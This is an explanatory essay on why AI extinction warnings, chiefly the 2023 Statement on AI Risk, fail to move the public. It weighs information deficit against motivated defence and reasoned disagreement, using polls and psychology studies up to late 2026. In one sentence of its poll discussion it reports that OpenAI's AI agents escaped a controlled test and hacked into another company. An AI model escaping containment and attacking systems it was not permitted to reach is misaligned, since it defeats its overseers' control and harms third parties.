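# Why AI risk warnings do or do not move the public: lack of information or psychological defence

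## Two explanations of public inaction on AI warnings

Since 2023, many artificial intelligence (AI) scientists and the heads of several companies that build AI have warned publicly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Many people have heard some version of these warnings and done little about them. The two main explanations are that people lack information, or that they have it but defend themselves against it because it is frightening or inconvenient.

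The best-known of these warnings is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation. The statement declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It concerns existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed as signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award in computer science, and the chief executives of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta had signed.

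The organisers thought experts found such worries hard to voice, and wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts held them. But they also claimed, based on one poll, that most Americans already saw AI as a threat to humanity's future. If that was right, ignorance of the danger can't fully explain the public's inaction.

*Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) notes that the question of existential risk from AI reached the White House and 10 Downing Street in 2023. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) calls the statement the most successful effort of its kind at catching public and media attention, but reports little strong evidence that it or similar warnings increased public interest in regulating AI. Web searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout, and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers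 carried stories of suicides linked to AI. The paper's verdict on the earlier campaign strategy deserves some caution, because search counts are a crude measure of public action and the paper argues for a different strategy.

They give three reasons for the weak response: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers that have no counterpart in their own lives. Only avoiding reminders of death is a psychological defence. Underestimating exponential growth is a failure of understanding, which a good explanation might correct, and the lack of personal reference points is neither ignorance nor self-protection. Arguments about public apathy often mix these kinds of explanation, which is a reason to define them separately.

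### The information-deficit model

The information-deficit model is the view that people fail to share experts' concern because they lack the facts, so giving them the facts will make them concerned. Nerlich (2017), in *Digging for the roots of the deficit model*, traced the term to a draft paper attacking the idea, which Brian Wynne, a scholar of science and society, wrote for a workshop in Lancaster in May 1988. She found two tenets in later descriptions of the model: that knowledge passes one way, from experts to a public with nothing to contribute, and that more knowledge makes people more favourable to science.

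Critics usually blamed Bodmer's *The public understanding of science* (1985), a report endorsed by the Royal Society. Nerlich reread it and found little of either tenet. The report argued that better understanding would improve public decisions, but expressly denied that people would then reach the "right" ones. One of her correspondents pointed to a passage closer to the stereotype, which noted that people who know more science give more support to basic research and concluded that scientists should explain its value. The model is therefore partly its opponents' construction, but it still shaped much research. *What can we learn from 25 years of PUS survey research?* (Bauer, Allum and Miller, 2007), a review of work on the public understanding of science, describes how researchers used surveys to test the expectation that "the more you know, the more you love it".

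That slogan does not suit AI warnings, because the original complaint was that an ignorant public worried too much. In 1988, Wynne and a co-author introduced the model with a quotation from a book on power production, whose author lamented that people feared abundant energy more than the greater hazards in their food and air. AI experts who sign warnings complain that the public worries too little. Both complaints rest on the same reasoning, that experts see the danger correctly and others lack what the experts know. But if general scientific knowledge makes people warmer towards technology, teaching more science could lower concern about AI. A deficit explanation of inaction on AI warnings therefore has to mean a lack of facts about the danger itself.

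Warnings can provide two kinds of information: that many experts are worried, and why they are. The 2023 statement provides only the first. It contains no argument, so readers have to decide how much weight to give the people who signed it.

### Motivated defence

Motivated defence is any process by which a person avoids, discounts or reinterprets a warning because accepting it would be painful or against their interests. The term covers processes from two research traditions whose members seldom cite each other.

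Motivated reasoning, a concept from experimental psychology, means weighing evidence in favour of a conclusion one wants to reach. The idea goes back at least to the 1950s, but the standard account is Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). Kunda distinguished the goal of being accurate from the goal of arriving at a particular answer. People with the second goal search memory for beliefs and rules that support the answer, and use them to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. They don't notice that a different wish would have brought different beliefs to mind, so the result seems objective to them. But they reach the conclusion they want only if they can find a plausible justification for it, and when they can't, they often accept the unwelcome one.

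The other tradition is psychoanalysis, which distinguishes denial, refusing to accept that a threatening fact is true, from disavowal, knowing the fact but living as if one did not. A review in Critical Inquiry of Alenka Zupančič's book on disavowal traces the concept to Freud, who did not separate it clearly from other kinds of repression, and to a 1964 essay by the French analyst Octave Mannoni, who did. The analyst Sally Weintrobe applied the distinction to climate change in 2012, in a text that the British Psychoanalytical Society's *Disavowal* reprints. On her account, denial, which she calls negation, is often a passing reaction to shock and can be the first step in mourning. She considers disavowal more dangerous because a person can admit the facts, minimise their importance and keep doing so indefinitely while unconscious anxiety builds. The claim about anxiety is hard to test because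 the anxiety is supposed to be unconscious. Weintrobe also distinguishes both from denialism, by which she means organised and funded campaigns of misinformation. People misled by such a campaign have bad information but may have no psychological defence against the facts.

Two further psychoanalytic terms, splitting and projection, are relevant to AI. Splitting is keeping incompatible perceptions or feelings apart, often by sorting things into wholly good and wholly bad, as when someone can picture AI only as a saviour or a destroyer. Projection is attributing one's own unwanted feelings or impulses to someone or something else. The psychoanalyst Hanna Segal used both terms in the 1980s to explain why the public was quiet about nuclear weapons.

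### Five things that "apathy" can mean

A person who does nothing after the 2023 statement may never have heard of it, or may have heard of it and not believed it. She may believe it enough to say so in a survey but feel no worry. She may worry when a pollster raises the subject but rank AI well below the cost of living and war. Or she may rank it near the top and still do nothing.

These states need different explanations. The information-deficit model easily accounts for people who haven't heard the warnings, and fairly well for those who don't believe them, though denial also produces disbelief. Disavowal describes people who accept the claim but don't change how they feel or act. How people rank the issue is a matter of salience, meaning its importance to them relative to other problems, which is different from how worried they say they are when asked. Trippenbach and colleagues cite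 polls in which around 60% of people express concern about losing control of AI, although the subject ranks low against other problems.

An issue can have low salience without any defect in the public, because attention is scarce. Nerlich quotes Jon D. Miller, a designer of influential surveys of scientific literacy, who warned in 1983 against treating inattention to science policy as ignorance. He wrote that many inattentive people are well educated and politically active on other issues, and everyone ignores most issues.

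People can also fail to act because they lack efficacy, the belief that a recommended action would work (response efficacy) and that they can carry it out (self-efficacy). The 2023 statement recommends no action to ordinary readers. Someone can accept every word of it and still conclude, without being ignorant or in denial, that a letter to a legislator would change nothing.

### People may have weighed the warning and rejected it

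Both main explanations assume that the warning deserves acceptance. On the deficit model, as Bauer and colleagues describe it, a knowledgeable public will agree with the experts. They report Wynne's complaint that this view is self-serving, because experts distrust a public they consider deficient, the public distrusts them in return, and the experts take that as further proof of the deficiency. Explaining inaction by defence mechanisms carries a similar risk, since people can dismiss an objection as a symptom instead of answering it.

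Some people who reject the warning plainly know the subject. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, responds directly to the 2023 statement. One of the four is a vice president at Google. They accept that a superintelligent AI, one better than people at almost any cognitive task, might conceivably kill everyone, but they consider it very unlikely. They argue that species have wiped out others by competing for resources, hunting or changing the environment, and that current AI could not wipe out humanity in any of these ways. AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and raw materials. For an AI to survive without people, machines would first have to run mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories unaided, and people would be able to see each step towards that and have a chance to intervene.

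Richards and colleagues also argue from priorities. Legislatures can pass only so many laws a year, and societies already spend little on deflecting asteroids, a known threat to the species, because other problems are likelier. The essay is weakest on manipulation. They acknowledge the argument that an AI could talk people into doing its physical work, and respond mainly by recommending work on present-day scams and misinformation. This may be good policy, but it doesn't show that an AI couldn't persuade people to do that work.

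Price, a philosopher, draws the opposite conclusion from "unlikely". He argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he offers that figure as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. He was criticising a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of AI doomsday. Richards and colleagues, who are critics of the 2023 statement, compare the case for prioritising extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else however improbable it is. Price accepts that tiny probabilities cause this problem, but says that the probabilities claimed for AI disaster are very far from tiny.

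So the dispute is largely about how probable the disaster is and whose estimate to trust, and well-informed people take both sides. But the average person who ignored the statement may not have weighed these arguments. Most people settle such questions with less effort, by noticing that experts disagree or by asking who is speaking and what they stand to gain.

### What each explanation predicts

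With reasoned disagreement added, there are three explanations to compare.

| | Information deficit | Motivated defence | Reasoned disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Effect of new facts** | Concern rises, most among people who knew least | Little change: people argue the facts away, or accept them and carry on as before | Concern changes only if the facts bear on the person's objection |
| **Effect of a stronger threat** | Concern rises with the danger described | Resistance grows, especially if there is no remedy | No change without new evidence; trust in the source may fall |
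| **Who resists most** | The least informed | Those who would lose most by accepting the warning | Those with counter-arguments or low trust in the source, experts included |
| **What reduces resistance** | Clearer facts, more widely spread | Making the danger easier to face, for instance by offering an action that works | Better evidence, or a source with nothing to gain |

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change attitudes or behaviour by describing a threat. In the extended parallel process model, an influential theory of fear appeals, people's response to a threat depends on efficacy, which is why the table includes a remedy under motivated defence.

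Several of these predictions overlap. If new facts have no effect, that counts against a simple deficit model but does not separate defence from disagreement. If a more alarming message backfires, the audience may be protecting itself, or it may have decided that the speaker exaggerates. If people become readier to act once someone shows them a useful action, they may have been defending themselves against the threat, or they may merely have thought action pointless. It would be stronger evidence of defence if showing them the action also made them more likely to believe the danger is real. The existence of a remedy is usually no evidence that a threat exists, so if learning about the remedy makes the threat more believable, people probably disbelieved it earlier partly because it was hard to bear.

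### Two readers of the same warning

Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, explain why it is difficult to infer a motive from a failure to respond. American Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to believe that human activity is a primary cause of climate change. A prominent explanation is that people reject information that contradicts their existing beliefs. Druckman and McGrath argue that the evidence fits equally well with the theory that people try to form accurate beliefs but disagree about which evidence is credible.

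Kunda recounts how critics in the 1970s used this objection to reinterpret the whole literature on motivated reasoning. One of her examples is a 1965 study in which smokers found the US Surgeon General's report on smoking less persuasive than non-smokers did. The report may have threatened them, or they may already have thought smoking was fairly safe, which might be part of why they smoked.

A small calculation shows how the same thing can happen with AI warnings. Two readers each think there is a 5% chance that the danger of extinction from AI is real, and both then read the 2023 statement. Each has to judge how likely the signatories would be to issue such a warning if the danger were real, and how likely if it were not.

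The first reader puts these probabilities at 0.9 and 0.3. In 1,000 situations like this one, the danger would be real in 50, and a warning would come in 45 of those. In the other 950 there would be no danger, but a warning would still come in 285. So 45 of the 330 warnings would be true, and hearing one should raise the first reader's estimate that the danger is real from 5% to about 14%.

The second reader thinks that company heads would warn almost regardless of the danger, because talk of godlike machines makes their products sound powerful. He puts the chance of a warning at 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.85 if it is not. He therefore expects the same 45 true warnings but about 808 false ones, and 45 out of 853 is 5.3%, so his estimate barely changes. Both readers have followed the rules of probability, and neither is showing psychological defence. They disagree only about the chance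 of a false alarm.

The second reader's suspicion appeared in the press from the start. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the question of whether the warning was a marketing ploy. The *Nature* editorial that Price criticises made a related charge, that the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. The suspicion fits some signatories better than others, since many held university posts and had no company to promote. If the second reader believes that only executives signed, learning otherwise would change his estimate, and the deficit model would be right about him after all.

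Repeating the warning widens the gap between the two readers' estimates. After three independent warnings, each judged by the same figures, the first reader reaches about 59% and the second about 6%. Real warnings are seldom independent, since the people who issue them talk to one another, so the true gap would be smaller. A different messenger would increase the second reader's estimate far more than repetition does. A single warning from someone he expected to raise a false alarm only one time in ten would move him from 5% to about 32%.

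This arithmetic explains only why someone might not change his mind. It doesn't justify indifference to a 5% risk, which is 500,000 times the limit that Price takes from aviation. If the second reader does nothing, it may be because he sees nothing useful to do, has more pressing problems, or is avoiding the thought.

A motivated reader would treat the source differently depending on what it said. Suppose that before reading the statement, she rates the signatories at 0.9 and 0.3, as the first reader does. After reading it, she finds reasons to distrust them and raises the second figure to 0.85, so her figures now match the second reader's. But the two would react differently if the same company heads announced that AI was perfectly safe. The second reader would dismiss that too, since he thinks they say whatever suits them, while the motivated reader would be reassured.

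Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes a test of this sort of double standard. The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people that a drop of saliva on a test strip would reveal a dangerous enzyme deficiency. They told some that green meant illness and others that green meant health. The strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour, so both groups saw the same result but had been told it meant opposite things. People demanded more evidence when the result pointed to the answer they didn't want.

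Kunda tested something closer to a public warning by giving people an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when the article presented the risk as serious. Among men, heavy and light consumers did not differ. Men presumably held similar beliefs about caffeine beforehand, so prior belief is a poor explanation of the women's doubt. This kind of defence biases people's judgement but does not make them ignore evidence. In a later, similar experiment, threatened readers rated a study's methods as weaker than other readers did, but they still distinguished its stronger features from its weaker ones.

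The caffeine design is hard to copy for extinction because it needs a group like the men, who hear the same claim but have nothing personal at stake, and extinction would kill everyone. Researchers can vary how serious or how close the danger sounds, or compare people whose income depends on AI with people whose income doesn't, but those two groups may also differ in what they know and whom they trust. Disavowal is even harder to detect, because a reader who disavows the danger could move to 14% as the first reader did, give that answer in a survey and live exactly as before.

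## What polls show about concern and inaction over AI

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans had heard the warnings about AI, and most told pollsters they were concerned about the danger. Only about a third called extinction a high risk. People have ranked AI low when researchers asked them to compare it with other problems, although the best such survey predates the events of 2026. Pollsters seem to have published almost nothing on how many people have acted.

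News organisations paid for most of the recent polls. Reuters commissioned an Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. ABC News and the Washington Post commissioned another from Ipsos in October, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. This poll used a panel that Ipsos recruits at random, which usually represents the public better than a panel people sign up for. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the university's own poll of 1,202 adults from late September. The survey on ranking comes from the Seismic Foundation, which employs Trippenbach and wants to mobilise the public over AI risk.

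| Stage | Result | What people answered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heard** | 69% | Had followed news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown | The Straits Times |
| **Think it likely** | 33% | See a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI | The Pulse of NH |
| **Worry** | 73% | Very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University |
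| **Rank it high** | No percentage | Placed AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment (five countries, June 2025) | Trippenbach and colleagues |
| **Have acted** | No figure | | |

### Hearing, believing and worrying

The 69% figure measures attention to one news story, and people may exaggerate how closely they follow the news. If the figure is roughly right, about three in ten adults missed the story, so not having heard a warning explains only a minority of the inaction.

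The share of Americans who believe AI threatens humanity depends heavily on the question. In mid-September, the research firm Public First asked 2,064 adults to rate the risk in an online poll for Politico. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% said AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. The top two answers total 37%, close to the 33% in the ABC poll. Headlines such as Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* add all three. Asking what AI *could* do produces similar totals. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October, 62% of registered voters thought AI could get out of control and threaten humanity's future, according to a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *對AI疑慮升高？* (2026). So roughly a third of Americans see a large danger, and another quarter or so see a moderate one.

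Far fewer people say AI is likely to cause human extinction when the question sets a deadline. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that publishes on the Effective Altruism Forum, surveyed 2,444 US adults online. Only 9% thought AI at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought so for 50 years. When YouGov asked that year without a time limit, 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to cause extinction. The 22% from 2023 and Politico's 63% therefore don't show that belief tripled.

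"Concerned" is also ambiguous. More than twice as many people say they are concerned about human survival as see a high risk of extinction. In April 2023 YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46% chose very or somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities objected that people might be reporting how likely they thought that outcome was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt.

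It asked instead how much people worried, in their daily lives, about the negative effects of AI on themselves and society. About 72% of respondents worried little or not at all, 21% a fair amount, and fewer than 10% a lot or more. The question covered every kind of harm, so daily worry about extinction alone was presumably rarer.

In the same survey, 51% supported a pause on certain kinds of AI research and 25% opposed it. Even if everyone who worried a fair amount or more backed the pause, at least 23% of adults must have backed it while worrying little or not at all. These views are compatible, since people can favour fire regulations without worrying much about fires. Rethink Priorities noted that it had no comparable figure for other issues, so the 72% who worried little or not at all may not be unusual. The share might be just as high for nuclear war, which 42% of respondents picked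 as the likeliest cause of human extinction, against 4% for AI. The survey took place a month before the *Statement on AI Risk*, and nobody seems to have repeated the daily-life question since.

### Where AI ranks, and what people do about it

The figure of about 60% concerned about losing control of AI comes partly from Seismic, which surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity, yet respondents ranked AI low among the problems they thought important. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the low ranking matters because politicians respond to the issues voters rank high, while officials, interest groups and institutions mostly settle the rest. The survey was done a year before the incidents of summer 2026, so AI may have risen in the ranking since.

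AI still competes with other major concerns. Between 1 and 19 October 2026, Gallup telephoned 1,057 registered voters and asked how much each of 11 issues mattered to their vote. The economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest, according to Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026). UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections* adds that 50% called the economy extremely important and 50% said the same of healthcare, while climate change came last with 29%. UA.News gives no figure for AI. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reports that in the same month, inflation became more important to Americans than at any other time in its four years as their top issue.

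AI can look like a top priority when a poll asks people to rate each goal separately, because they can call several important. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports on an October poll of this kind by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre. About 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and almost as many said the same about protecting workers.

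There is only indirect evidence about whether people act on their concern. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. The institute, an advocacy group that describes its research as independent, asked more than a dozen questions about what governments and companies should do, but its report gives no figure for what the respondents themselves had done.

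In September a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could end humanity. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that the warning had 142 million views on X and named several members of Congress who called for new rules or raised the alarm. Views are a weak measure of action because viewing a post takes no effort.

Opposition to data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, is a better example. It had become prominent in major election races by October, and Axios links the wider backlash to tangible concerns such as power bills and lost jobs. People evidently mobilise over AI when the harm is local and they have a particular building to oppose.

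### What has changed since 2023

Concern about extinction from AI stood at 46% in April 2023, and YouGov (2023) found 43% that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% in a survey of 1,110 adults a year later. By September 2026 concern had risen again, but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports a rise from 42% to 61% among liberals since 2023, while concern among conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

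If lack of information were the whole explanation, the news should have moved both groups. The YouGov figures fit two explanations of the conservatives' response. They may have been protecting their party loyalty, since President Trump had called the warnings a "hoax", or they may have found Trump more credible than the heads of AI companies and updated on a source they trusted.

Polls show no clear effect from the events of summer 2026. OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. In September Coxon resigned and the companies called for a slowdown. Between August and 20 September the share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% to 39%, but two polls of about 1,300 people can differ by nearly 4 points by chance. In Quinnipiac's late-September poll 53% expected AI to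 do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. In October 62% thought AI could escape control, which was also close to Reuters/Ipsos's result from August 2025.

Gallup (2026) found that the share of people who believe AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39%. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers now worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier.

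Polls differ on whether younger or older people are more concerned about AI. The Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports rising concern among young adults. In the ABC poll, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those over 40. The AI Policy Institute found the opposite pattern: 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. The institute asked a different question and recruited respondents from opt-in panels, so I give less weight to its age breakdown than to its overall totals.

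### Is it apathy?

In an Associated Press poll, 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast. A Quinnipiac poll found that 86% favour making companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing AI down would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing.

Some of the remaining 32%, who were unsure or did not answer, might be apathetic. The low daily worry in 2023 might also reflect apathy, but people who rarely think about a danger can still want the government to deal with it. The polls mostly show that the public is uneasy about AI but considers other things more pressing.

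### Why concerned people might do nothing

In a second study from 2023, Rethink Priorities showed people the *Statement on AI Risk* and asked those who disagreed with it to explain why. Among the 31% who disagreed (a few hundred people), 36% said other priorities mattered more, 23% did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 22% said AI was not a threat yet. The statement probably encouraged the most common answer by comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. About 9% thought AI would stay under human control, often because they believed computers do only what people program them to do. Better information might correct that mistaken belief.

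Many of these respondents said they were more worried about nuclear war or climate change than about AI. Somebody who was mainly avoiding thoughts of mass death would be unlikely to bring up nuclear war, so these answers count against the idea that people ignore AI warnings because they avoid all reminders of death. People can still use "other priorities" as an excuse not to think about something frightening, and they may find a familiar danger easier to think about than a new one.

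Some people who see AI as a threat feel unable to control it, and many expect little from government. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, expects AI to threaten his job and compared the larger danger to the film *Terminator*. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he told the Associated Press. In a CBS News poll, two-thirds thought government policy would probably or certainly not ensure that AI is used appropriately. Fox News polling put confidence that the federal government can regulate AI properly at 39% in 2023 and 36% in January 2026, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

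People who feel helpless may defend themselves psychologically by playing down a danger they cannot escape. If so, those who expect the least from the government should see the least danger. But CBS News found that people who doubted the government were especially likely to believe that AI would lead to job losses. This is only weak evidence against psychological defence, since pessimistic people may give gloomy answers to both questions, and losing a job is much easier to contemplate than extinction.

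A person may believe that action would work and still free-ride by leaving it to others. Suppose a million letters to Congress would together cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point, each contributing equally. One letter then lowers the risk by one in 100 million. If the writer values her own life at $10 million, the letter is worth ten cents to her, which hardly justifies the effort of writing it. If 330 million Americans each value their lives at the same amount, the letter is worth $33 million to them collectively.

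So a fully informed person who feels no need to avoid the subject could still decide not to write, unless she cares a good deal about other people's safety. Her survey answers would match those of someone in disavowal. To tell the two apart, a pollster would have to ask whether they would act if they knew many others would.

People may keep quiet because they wrongly believe that few others share their concern. To test this, Rethink Priorities asked respondents in 2023 what share of the population thought extinction from AI within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, but the actual figure was 9%. Respondents overestimated how many others agreed, so a mistaken belief that few did cannot explain their silence. Rethink Priorities also suggested that some respondents may have hidden their own belief for fear of looking unhinged, but it could not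 distinguish this from simple misjudgement. Opinion has changed enough since then that the question is worth asking again.

Agreeing with a pollster commits people to nothing. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure somebody addresses it. The survey put both claims in one statement, so respondents who accepted only one could not say so. Democrats and Republicans were five points apart on this statement (87% and 82%), but 16 points apart in the ABC poll on whether extinction is a high risk (40% and 24%). Many people probably agreed with the statement because it sounded reasonable, without having a firm view of the danger.

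Support for a particular policy also depends on the alternative pollsters offer. Among the institute's respondents, 57% preferred a local ban on data centres when the alternative was data centres with no rules on AI, but only 38% did when the alternative was data centres with safety rules. Support for regulation in general held up better. Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%. These answers are some evidence of what people prefer, because respondents had to choose between policies, but choosing a policy in a survey takes far less effort than campaigning for it.

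Pollsters could run an experiment to test whether inaction comes from psychological defence or from low efficacy, the feeling that one can do little about the risk. They would tell a random half of respondents about a practical step that ordinary people can take to reduce the risk, then ask everyone how likely they think extinction is and whether they would act. If defence is the cause, learning about the step should make the danger more believable, whereas if low efficacy is the cause, it should only make people more willing to act.

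## Does knowledge change minds? Evidence from science literacy and climate change

Learning relevant facts usually changes people's beliefs a little, but there is much less evidence that it leads them to act. Most of the research is on subjects other than AI. Climate change is the closest parallel, because scientists also warn of a danger and complain that the public worries too little about it.

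### From the Royal Society's report to the first surveys

Bodmer and his colleagues wrote their report in 1985, when British scientists felt under attack. They wanted ordinary people to be able to judge rival claims about acid rain or nuclear power, and they thought many people compared risks badly. They cited Richard Peto's calculation that, of 1,000 young people who smoke regularly, one will be murdered, six will die in traffic accidents and 250 will die early from smoking. The deficit model is most plausible here because the fact is short and surprising, and a smoker can act on it.

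Bodmer's group also admitted that little was known about the effects of understanding science. Many surveys had measured people's attitudes to science, but far fewer had measured their understanding of it. The group asked whether people who understand more science use it when they make personal decisions or form views on public policy, and recommended that a research council fund research on the question.

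They did have a hint from a 1982 American survey. Among the fifth of respondents who were most interested in science and knew most about it, 90% thought its benefits had outweighed its harms, compared with 66% of the least attentive three-fifths. But the survey sorted people by interest as well as knowledge, and people who enjoy science would probably rate it highly whatever they knew.

Meanwhile, the deficit model fell out of favour in Britain. In 2000 a House of Lords committee criticised it for treating the public as passive recipients of expert knowledge, and institutions moved towards dialogue, as the Royal Society recounted in its 2026 sequel to the 1985 report. The committee's complaint was largely about how scientists should treat people, not whether facts persuade them. The public still wants facts. In a 2025 British survey that the Society cites, three-fifths of respondents felt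 they heard too little about science.

### A small correlation in 193 surveys

*Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) was the largest early test of whether people who know more science like it more. The team pooled 193 national surveys from 40 countries, covering 1989 to 2004. Many of the surveys used a quiz that researchers in the United States and Britain developed in 1988, with true-or-false statements such as "all radioactivity is man-made". The team used the raw data because journals tend to publish positive results, which would have inflated an average of published findings. They also held age, sex and education constant.

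The average association between knowledge and favourable attitudes was 0.08. If one person's quiz score is a standard deviation higher than another's, roughly the difference between a good score and an average one, her attitude will on average be 0.08 standard deviations more favourable. In about 52 of 100 such pairs, the more knowledgeable person would have the more favourable attitude.

The association between textbook knowledge and attitudes to science in general was stronger, at 0.14. The association with attitudes to genetically modified food was close to zero, but it rose to about 0.07 when the quiz tested biology and genetics, so knowledge of the subject itself predicted people's views of this technology better than general textbook knowledge did. The association between textbook knowledge and attitudes to environmental science was slightly negative. One statement used to measure those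 attitudes was that modern science will solve our environmental problems with little change to our way of life, which well-informed people may have had good reasons to doubt.

In *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (2024), Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues later found a positive correlation between knowledge and attitudes in all but one of 144 countries. The association is very widespread but too weak for differences in knowledge to explain most of the differences in people's attitudes. This doesn't rule out that teaching people something would change their minds, because the surveys compare different people at one moment instead of tracking people as they learn. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already like science may read more about it. Allum and colleagues deliberately made no causal claim.

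### Why better-informed Americans disagreed more about climate change

Those surveys measured how much people approved of science. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) asked whether people who know more science worry more about a danger that scientists warn of, which is closer to the problem of AI warnings. A representative sample of 1,540 American adults rated the risk from climate change from 0 to 10. They also took a quiz on basic physics and biology and solved 14 word problems that measured numeracy, the ability to use numbers. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents, not the 10 cents that first comes to mind.

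The word problems tested a second version of the deficit model, in which people lack careful reasoning as well as facts. On this view, they rely on gut reactions, which are stronger for terrorism than for a slow, remote danger. If either version were right, people with higher scores should have worried more about climate change, but they worried slightly less. The correlation with concern was −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy, too small for either ability to have mattered much across the whole sample.

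Ratings of climate risk differed greatly with people's values. "Hierarchical individualists", who respect social rank and dislike interference with business, rated the risk at 3.15 on average. "Egalitarian communitarians", who distrust commerce and want society to look after people's needs, rated it at 7.4. This gap was wider than the predicted gap between conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats.

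As combined scores for science literacy and numeracy rose, concern about climate change rose slightly among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and fell among hierarchical individualists (−0.12), so the gap between the groups widened. The gap over nuclear power also widened with literacy. These results count against a defence that supporters of the deficit model could offer, which is that people copy their group because they can't assess the evidence themselves. If that were the reason, people should copy less as they become more capable, and the groups should converge.

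Kahan and colleagues attribute this to the social consequences of disagreeing with one's group. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about climate change may find his colleagues avoiding him, and so may an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax. Neither can change the climate by holding a correct opinion, so each does best by agreeing with the people around them. Someone who reasons well is better at finding arguments for the group's position. In Science News' *Climate skepticism not rooted in science illiteracy*, the political scientist Arthur Lupia similarly said that some of the most scientifically literate critics listen to experts only to produce counterarguments.

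This is motivated reasoning driven by the desire to belong. The explanation doesn't require anyone in the refinery to find climate change frightening, unlike the idea that people ignore AI warnings because they can't bear to think about extinction.

### Other explanations of the widening gap

Kahan and colleagues called their interpretation provisional and said it needed experimental support. The gap between the groups also widened only modestly. A rough calculation from their correlations puts it at about 3.6 points among people who scored one standard deviation below average and about 4.9 points among those one standard deviation above. Most of the disagreement was present even among people who did badly on the quiz.

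Part of the widening could come from people who had no settled view. Allum and colleagues describe research by Evans and Durant, who found that better-informed people answer attitude questions more consistently. Suppose the true gap is 4.9 points at every level of literacy, but a little over a quarter of the low scorers in both groups pick a number roughly at random. Those random answers would have the same average in both groups, so the measured gap among low scorers would shrink to about 3.6 points. High scorers would then look more polarised even if they were no more biased than low scorers.

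Differences in trust, which Druckman and McGrath emphasised, could also produce the pattern, because a person who follows science closely probably knows which experts her side trusts.

*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic, 2017) tested for bias more directly by asking 1,111 Americans to interpret a small table of numbers. For some of them, the table showed what happened to patients who did or didn't use a skin cream. In one version, 223 of the users got better and 75 got worse, while 107 of the non-users got better and 21 got worse. The cream did harm, because 75% of users improved compared with 84% of non-users. But someone who compared only 223 with 107 could easily conclude that it worked.

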